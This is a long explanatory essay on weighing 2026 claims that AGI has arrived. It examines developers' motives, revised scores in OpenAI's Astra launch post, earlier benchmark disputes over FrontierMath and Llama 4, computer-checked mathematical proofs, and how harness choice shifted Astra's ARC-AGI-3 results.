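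A reputation for having reached AGI first would help a company compete. Merchant, in an essay for the AI Now Institute, argues that the idea of AGI has long supported OpenAI's case to investors, because the company had no business model before its first popular products and its leaders believed that AGI would eventually bring profits. Walsh told Information Age that he agreed with Altman's description of AGI as an irrelevant marketing term, but said that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds.

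Nvidia gains from AGI claims because it sells the chips and owns shares in companies that buy them. According to The Next Web, it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and held $99 billion in shares of its customers. Its latest quarterly revenue was $96 billion, up 106% in a year. In his post, Huang promoted the chips that had trained Astra and said OpenAI would soon have many more. Crusoe gains because it is raising billions, and the birthplace of AGI is easier to pitch to lenders than an ordinary data centre.

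Nvidia's share price fell by 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, so if he hoped to raise it, he did not succeed that day. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%, and Luria thought investors were responding to OpenAI's return to the technical lead. One day's prices are weak evidence of what investors believe about AGI, because many other things affect them.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that inflation-adjusted interest rates would be a cleaner signal. He expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add about one point to these rates, so investors who expected AI to bring growth of 10% should push them towards 10%. Astra barely moved these rates. Halperin also cited research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds tended to drop when a major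 model came out, typically by a little over 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for weeks. Bond investors apparently didn't expect an economic transformation, although a system could meet some definitions of AGI long before it changed the growth rate.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Nvidia would profit from announcing AGI whether or not it had arrived, so Huang would have just as much reason to announce it if he were right. The motive matters because it raises the chance of a false announcement, which is 60% in the invented example.

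### Why the claim was cheap to make

While the clause with Microsoft was in force, formally declaring AGI would have been a serious step for OpenAI. Microsoft stood to lose revenue, so it had reason to demand proof, and a rejection by the expert panel could have embarrassed OpenAI shortly before a share sale. After the companies removed the clause, no contract partner had that reason to demand proof. When asked before the briefing how significant a declaration of AGI would be, Altman said it had no significance.

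Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative if both sides want the same outcome, as when two people in a narrow corridor tell each other which way they will step. A company selling shares and an investor deciding what to pay for them want different outcomes, so the investor can't rely on the company's word in the same way.

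Brockman could have backed his claim with a penalty for being wrong. For example, OpenAI might have promised refunds if Astra failed at a published list of office jobs. Instead, it charged customers $10 per million tokens (small pieces of text) they sent to the model and $50 per million the model produced, whether or not anyone considered it AGI.

The end of the clause removed one reason for suspicion, since critics could no longer dismiss an AGI claim as a way for OpenAI to escape its payments to Microsoft.

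### Why insiders are still worth hearing

A developer's staff see its models months before the public does. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, and that staff knew from their first conversations with it that it would change the world. The public couldn't use it until March 2023. An outsider who ignored every statement from OpenAI during those months would have missed information about what AI could already do.

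In September 2026, too, OpenAI knew things the public didn't. Within days of the AGI claims, it disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and said that an internal model more capable than Astra had generated it. The AGI Society noted that the proof still awaited independent scrutiny and that Astra can't necessarily do what a different system can. But the disclosure suggests that Brockman may have been drawing on results his audience hadn't seen when he spoke of an AGI era and wondered whether the next model might be the one.

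Insiders also have reputations to lose. Brockman has to recruit researchers who know the models as well as he does and would notice an absurd claim. This risk constrains statements that can turn out wrong, but it is a much weaker constraint on claims that leave AGI undefined. Huang announced AGI in March and again in September, and there is little sign that the first announcement harmed his standing.

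Statements from insiders who disagree can be more useful than those of a single confident executive. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to The Next Web, he called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. This doesn't contradict Brockman, since a company could reach AGI and still need to slow down. But a call to slow down could lose OpenAI money and its technical lead, so it is better evidence of what Pachocki believes than a celebratory statement would have been.

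A company's staff can know a model's abilities and still misjudge how the public will respond to it. By Brockman's account, OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, and he didn't expect the public to love a model that his staff already found disappointing beside GPT-4. Whether a system meets a definition of AGI based on economic value depends on what happens when millions of people use it in ordinary jobs, which a developer's staff can't observe before release. They are better placed to report how a model performed on tasks they gave it, particularly when they publish the results with enough detail for others to check them.

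## How developers' published scores and proofs hold up

OpenAI published dozens of test results with Astra on 3 September 2026. It put the launch post online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took it down, and republished it later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that the scores on five tests had changed. OpenAI said it couldn't disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

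### Changes to the Astra launch post

| Score | First copy | Revised copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Recent software flaws (ExploitBench), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
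| Coding (Terminal-Bench), Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Healthcare (HealthBench), Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Healthcare (HealthBench), Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The largest change, a drop of almost ten percentage points, was to a competitor's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead doubled to nearly 20 points while many people were reading the post for the first time. Fable's score was back up to 83% by the next evening, and OpenAI later restored the original 87.8%.

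Some changes made Astra look worse. Doubling Sol's score on recent software flaws shrank Astra's improvement over its predecessor, and both Claude models gained on the healthcare test. The changes that lasted raised Astra's coding score by 0.2 points and each Claude model's healthcare score by between one and two points, so the later copy is slightly less flattering to Astra than the first.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Noise of that size could easily account for 0.2 points in coding, but it doesn't explain Fable's fall well. Nearly all the Tier 4 scores fit a set of 41 problems, although OpenAI's post doesn't give the number. If there were 41, Fable went from 36 right answers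 to 32. Forlini also pointed out that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, in which case noise in OpenAI's runs would not have affected them.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected selective re-running, in which a company repeats a test under different conditions until it gets a number it likes. They told Forlini that a company could do this very quickly and that it would help with marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model version, settings and grading are usually still shifting in the last days before a launch.

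The restored figures are evidence against the idea that OpenAI kept whichever number looked best, though it restored some of them only after Forlini's article. Reuel and Hardy described what a company could do but had no proof that OpenAI had done it. Readers could check with a log of every run, but OpenAI hasn't published one. Vincent Sunn Chen wants companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

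### The disputes over o3 and Llama 4

OpenAI had faced a more serious dispute over the FrontierMath score of its o3 model, which it demonstrated in December 2024. o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored less than 2%, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). The problems were new and unpublished, so a model shouldn't have been able to learn the answers from the internet. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the public didn't learn this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3.

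Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems from Epoch and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch, said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

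Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept that promise. Even if it did, a developer with access to the problems could see which kinds of mathematics its model was bad at and collect similar material for training. Marcus raised this possibility when he told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the problems. He had no evidence that it had, but he had good reason to ask, because OpenAI had paid for the test, could see most of the answers and had announced the score itself.

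In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that customers could use and got about 10%, according to Business Ghana. Crouse, in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that two other OpenAI models did better. The launch figure of 25% may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, which nobody could buy. Epoch used a different set of problems, 290 instead of 180, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing power. The model had also changed. A member of OpenAI's staff said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use, and ARC Prize said every released version was smaller than the one it had tested before launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported a similar drop on ARC Prize's own reasoning tests.

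OpenAI also commissioned harder problems for FrontierMath, so its staff may have seen some of the Tier 4 problems before Astra scored 97.6% on them. Such access is unlikely to explain most of that score, since a competitor's model, Fable 5.1, reached 87.8%.

Meta faced a similar complaint in April 2025. It advertised Llama 4's high position on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The model on the leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and developers who downloaded Llama 4 got a different one. Meta denied that it had inflated its scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini reported. LeCun had inside knowledge, but he had already left Meta, so the admission was less damaging to him than it would have been to the company.

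*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let some large companies test several models privately and publish only the scores they wanted. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4 came out. A high score picked from 27 attempts is weaker evidence of quality than the same score from a single attempt.

### How an accurate number can mislead

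The settings of a test can change a result a great deal. OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench to test whether a model could turn software flaws discovered between June and August 2026 into working attacks. Astra scored 39%. According to a footnote in the later copy of the launch post, Astra's predecessor, Sol, scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is therefore about 7 times or about 3.4 times Sol's, depending on which Sol result is used. The 11.5% may seem fairer because, according to the footnote, customers using Sol's maximum setting wouldn't face the turn limit, but OpenAI had told Forlini that this score came from a reasoning level it didn't sell.

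OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning it tried several levels of reasoning and reported the best score. A customer has to choose a level in advance and pay for it. OpenAI also ran its tests in a research environment or through its service for developers, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different results. On one coding benchmark, it gave Astra extra instructions, such as one to avoid unnecessary complexity, though it said it hadn't optimised them for the test.

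Choosing the best of several runs raises a score even if nothing else changes. Suppose a model averages 80%, with a standard deviation of two points between runs. The best of five runs will average about 82.3%. If an equally capable competitor gets only one run, the published table will usually show the first model ahead.

Giving a model several attempts at each question has a similar effect. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol's failures had been pure bad luck, its score within four attempts would have been:

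1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 96%

It fell far short of that, so many of the tasks must have been beyond it however often it tried. OpenAI published both figures for both models, which is how such results should be reported. A table comparing Astra's 99.2% on repeated attempts with Sol's 55.9% on a single attempt would have been accurate, but it would have made the gap look a third larger than it is when both models get one attempt.

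Test questions can also leak into the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 20 of 100 questions and can solve half of the rest, it will score 60% instead of 50%. OpenAI built its summer version of ExploitBench partly because it worried that models had already seen older software flaws. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39% on the new one. The drop may be due to memorisation, a harder test, or both. The new version contains only 20 flaws, all serious ones in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser, and OpenAI says some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

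A comparison can be unfair even when both scores are correct. The launch post compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that only Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without that caveat. Sometimes the mismatch helps the competitor. On two other benchmarks, OpenAI's scores for Fable came from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

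A percentage also doesn't show how many questions a model answered. One error in 24 questions and 42 errors in 1,000 both give a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but in the smaller test a single extra error would double the rate. Reuel and Hardy complained that Astra's system card, the technical document that should explain the tests, doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's hallucination benchmark. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% and back was large or trivial.

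Finally, developers decide which tests to include. The English copy of OpenAI's launch post gives Astra a score of 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. Three Claude models scored higher. A Dutch copy lists the three Claude scores but omits Astra's. It also includes results for theoretical computer science and the easier tiers of FrontierMath, which the English copy lacks. These differences may be accidents of translation and updating, but they show how easily a developer can add or omit results without readers noticing.

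### Measurements that only the developer can make

Outsiders can at least try to repeat a public benchmark, but they can't repeat a company's measurements of its own internal work. Some of the most relevant evidence about AGI comes from these internal measurements, because they concern real jobs instead of exam questions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measures how much AI agents speed up the company's own research. It estimates that when researchers gave the agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

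The mix of tasks changed during those months, so part of the increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

A change in the mix of tasks could raise the overall success rate even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of monitoring tasks and 10% of programming tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks researchers give them, the overall rate is 22%. If it makes up three fifths, the rate is 46%. The real agents almost certainly did improve, since OpenAI released a much stronger model in September, but we can't tell from the overall rates how much of the rise came from the models.

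The method also leaves room for error. OpenAI explained in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded. It also estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and it excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 46 of 100 tasks with clear outcomes succeeded and another 50 tasks were uncertain, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%, depending on how many of the uncertain tasks succeeded. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks it had excluded.

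The September report also said that OpenAI had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is closer to an operational definition than anything Brockman or Huang offered. But as Gear Live (2026) observed, OpenAI handled every step itself, from choosing and defining the goal to judging whether it had succeeded. OpenAI's own data also show that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

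Other figures in the reports measure activity. In August OpenAI's research staff got 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and by October they averaged 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that OpenAI hadn't shown that 3.1 times the running time produced 3.1 times as much science. Researchers also ran more experiments, but they had more computing power.

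The reports still deserve some weight. OpenAI warned that its measurements were preliminary, and it published unflattering results that nobody outside could have discovered. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer would be hard to explain if the agents were useless.

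An outsider can check such claims if the developer allows it. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic. METR found that the company's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't retrace the reasoning behind METR's independent opinion.

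### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematical results are different because a reader can check a proof without access to the company that produced it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI revised 14 more on the day of the withdrawals and made further corrections later that month.

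The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI was willing to admit mistakes, but also that nobody had checked every manuscript thoroughly before release. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reported that the company had warned readers in its notes that some results not written in a formal language might contain errors.

About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which an author writes the theorem and every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results under fixed rules. If a proof has a plus sign that should be a minus, a tired human reader may miss it, but the kernel rejects the proof at the next step, which no longer follows.

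Anyone can download the Lean file and check the proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, what they stood to gain or how many attempts failed first. Readers therefore don't have to trust the person who ran the test, as they do with a benchmark score. They have to trust only Lean's kernel, which many people have examined, and the axioms, which Lean can list on request.

A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the author claims to have proved. At Astra's launch, for example, OpenAI announced a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. A careless author could write this in Lean in a way that allowed a prime to form a pair with itself. Such pairs are zero apart, so the theorem would follow immediately from the existence of infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, but it would not establish the announced result.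 Checking a statement of a few lines is much easier than checking a proof of several hundred pages, but it still requires someone who understands the subject.

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof covers half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts had accepted the proof.

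The committee could judge things that Lean can't, such as whether the formal definitions capture what physicists mean by the theory. It could also judge who deserved credit. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on. That affects how much of the achievement belongs to the AI, but not whether the theorem is true. Together, the computer check and the committee's acceptance are far stronger evidence than any score in the Astra launch post, because they don't rely on OpenAI's word.

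### What a correct proof doesn't show

A proof shows that a system succeeded once, not how often it fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That is a remarkable rate for problems that mathematicians had left open, but a reader who saw only the figure "722 manuscripts" would get a very different impression. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model would also want to know what it did with the other 91%, because a model that reports that it couldn't solve a problem is much more useful than one that produces a convincing but false proof.

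A Lean file also can't show who or what wrote it. OpenAI's October manuscripts aren't evidence about Astra, because they came from a model OpenAI hadn't released (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). According to the AGI Society, Astra's part in the proposed Navier–Stokes proof was to put the stronger model's work into a form that a computer could check. That takes skill, but it is different from finding the proof.

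The result about prime numbers does concern Astra itself. It improved on a human record of 240, which the mathematician Julia Stadlmann had set shortly before. OpenAI wrote that Astra "helped establish" the new bound, which could mean anything from finding the main idea to tidying up the calculations. The company published the proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning. Mathematicians can verify the proof, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how much help Astra received.

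Success in mathematics does not establish generality either. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, so proving even a very hard theorem would not raise its total. The October problems ranged over geometry, algebra and computer science, and a system that can reason so well in all of them could plausibly have abilities that carry over to other work. OpenAI's agents do seem to be useful in research as well as in pure mathematics. But mathematics is unusually convenient for AI because a computer can check whether a formal proof is right, while nurses, sales managers and most office workers have no such check on their work.

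## What outside testing shows and where it stops

When a computer can't check the work, the next best evidence is a test that someone other than the developer designs and runs. For the AGI claims of September 2026, the most important such test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize built. OpenAI advertised Astra's 99.9% score, but ARC Prize did the testing. It also published a second score of 62.7%, along with costs, human results and recordings of play.

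### How the games and the scoring work

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. In one game, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a pattern at the top left. There are 135 games, each with several levels that build on the earlier ones. According to ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned from text.

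The score compares the number of moves an AI makes with the number a person needed for the same level:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

If a person finished in 10 moves, an AI that took 20 gets 25% and one that took 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio of human moves to AI moves penalizes a program that tries everything until something works. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score. Later levels carry more weight, and the final score is the average over all the games.

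Similar headline scores can therefore reflect very different performance. A model would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more moves than people needed. It would score about 67% if it matched people on the first four levels of every five-level game and never finished the fifth. The recordings show which of these happened.

### Who the humans were

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play its games in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it without help. The players didn't know the study had anything to do with AI, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

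The launch slogan, "Humans score 100%", meant that some people could finish each game, not that most could. In the full results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI later estimated from the same recordings that the average tester would have scored 48%.

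The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, which leaves out anyone who got stuck. An AI that scores 100% has matched typical successful players on every game, which is well beyond what the average person managed. A near-perfect score is therefore harder to reach, and more impressive, than "human level" suggests.

At launch, ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, comparing models with the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained. It switched to the median in April because a lucky early choice could decide who came second, and it raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The changes added about half a percentage point to scores. ARC Prize announced them publicly when no model had reached 1%, so it is very unlikely to have made them to help a particular developer.

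### Keeping the games secret

ARC Prize published only 25 of its games because a puzzle is easy for someone who has already seen the answer. It divided the other 110 into two hidden sets of 55. It runs the more secret set on its own servers for a public competition. Companies such as OpenAI don't hand over their models, so ARC Prize tests these models by sending the other set, move by move, to the company's computers. It calls this set "semi-private" because some of it could leak.

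ARC Prize requires every company it tests to agree not to keep the data. Nobody outside the company can check whether it complies, but the agreement is much stronger protection than Epoch AI had for its FrontierMath problems, most of which OpenAI owned and could read.

A developer can also prepare its model for the test without seeing any hidden game, by training it on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours of an ARC puzzle, although ARC Prize had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code in its instructions. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that he always asks companies whether they have trained on ARC. He has to rely on their answers, and ARC Prize's account of the Astra results doesn't include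 OpenAI's answer.

ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and hidden scores, since a change could reveal a leak. But it describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones in its technical paper, and the public games as harder in its current testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better. Until ARC Prize clarifies which set is harder, outsiders will struggle to use the gap as a warning of a leak.

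### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, each with two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old material instead of dropping it.

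| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

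The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The better results also cost less, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work the game out again at every move.

ARC Prize also compared the number of moves Astra and people needed. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which designed the test and had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games.

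People are still far cheaper. A human attempt cost ARC Prize about $13 before bonuses, while the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. All twelve Astra runs exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's policy sets for a single run. ARC Prize published the costs, so the exception is public, but a developer whose expensive model went untested could reasonably complain.

Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% on the same games with the standard harness, so those are the fair scores to compare. The gain is very large for one generation, but it accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between Sol's score and Astra's advertised 99.9%. The other 37 come from the change of harness.

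OpenAI also had several good scores to choose from. According to The Next Web, the draft it sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. The published post used the best of the twelve scores. ARC Prize runs each test once, so a difference of one point may be chance.

### Which harness is fair

The argument over harnesses began before Astra. In July 2026, Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI staff examined the attempts and found that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some short notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

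OpenAI reran the public games with two of its standard settings turned on, one that kept the model's reasoning and one that summarised old messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that a test should use the settings customers get, since it trains its models to work that way. OpenAI had a motive to object, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken the record with 30.2% five days earlier. But anyone with access to the model can repeat the experiment on the public games.

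ARC Prize kept its interface minimal for two main reasons: scores are hard to compare if each company arranges the test to suit its own model, and a harness can contain human intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run its own code to search through its past moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness's designers had solved part of the problem for the model, and their solution didn't carry over. ARC Prize believes a real AGI wouldn't need such help.

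The Duke result is good evidence against harnesses designed for these games. It doesn't count against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no strategy for the games and are available to every developer on OpenAI's service. Kamradt had made a similar distinction in the spring, when he objected to people writing clever instructions for the model but accepted whatever a company had built into its service for general use. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, agreed in his reply to OpenAI that general-purpose settings are allowed. He admitted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

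OpenAI was right on the narrower point that a harness that erases a model's thoughts after every move gives it a handicap the human players didn't have, since they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. But ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it is less likely to notice if a model is recalling something from training instead of working it out. The 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do for a customer, and the 62.7% is better for comparing it with models tested the same way.

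The choice of harness determines whether Astra's result supports an AGI claim. The technical paper defines beating the test as matching human efficiency on unfamiliar games, averaged over the hidden set. Astra effectively does this with one harness and falls well short with the other. ARC Prize also wrote in September that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the *standard* harness, a condition Astra does not meet. If Microsoft and OpenAI had written "human-level on ARC-AGI-3" into their contract without naming a harness, they could have reached opposite conclusions on the same day, each citing a genuine result from the same independent tester.

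Other harnesses make the boundary even harder to draw. ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The Next Web reported that Claude Opus 5, the model that scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia had built. If the harness counts as part of the system, an older model may also have passed.

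### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize released the full benchmark on 25 March 2026, when the best AI score was below 1%. The table combines the launch figures with later ones from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
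| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

These scores don't all come from the same harness, as the figures for Sol and Astra show, so the curve exaggerates how quickly the models themselves improved. They still improved very fast. In the spring, models kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris and Pong. In the painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed within six moves that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. By September, Astra was writing compact notes on a game's rules and carrying out multi-step plans.

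People who knew the test well didn't expect this. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for the project, told Push to Talk in the spring that he doubted a large company could solve it with money and computing power, and that he thought it would take a completely new kind of system. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which are familiar methods.

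The benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a model that scores above 97%, and the differences between those scores are too small to mean much. It still separates them from weaker models, since xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September and an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 6%. ARC Prize lists no score for Claude Fable 5.1, Astra's closest rival at launch, so nobody could tell from this test how far ahead Astra was.

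Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly full marks in less than six months, even though ARC Prize had hired eleven developers and built its own game engine. ARC-AGI-1, by comparison, was useful for about five years. A certifier that used fixed tasks would have to replace them constantly and reconsider the pass mark each time.

### The "receipt" for the absence of AGI

When ARC Prize published its human data in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In September, it said it had made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Critics could fairly ask whether ARC Prize changed what its test meant once a model passed.

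The two statements are compatible. ARC Prize reasoned that an AGI could do anything ordinary people can, and that people can finish these games, so a system that can't finish them is not an AGI. It doesn't follow that a system that can finish them is one.

What ARC Prize said in the spring is less clear-cut than its September summary suggests. Its launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), contains no warning about saturation. The clearest early statement comes from Donkers, who told Push to Talk that saturation wouldn't mean AGI, but that as long as the benchmark remained unsolved "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI." In the same article, Kamradt called the absence of AGI a falsifiable claim that would stop being true when AI could do anything a human can.

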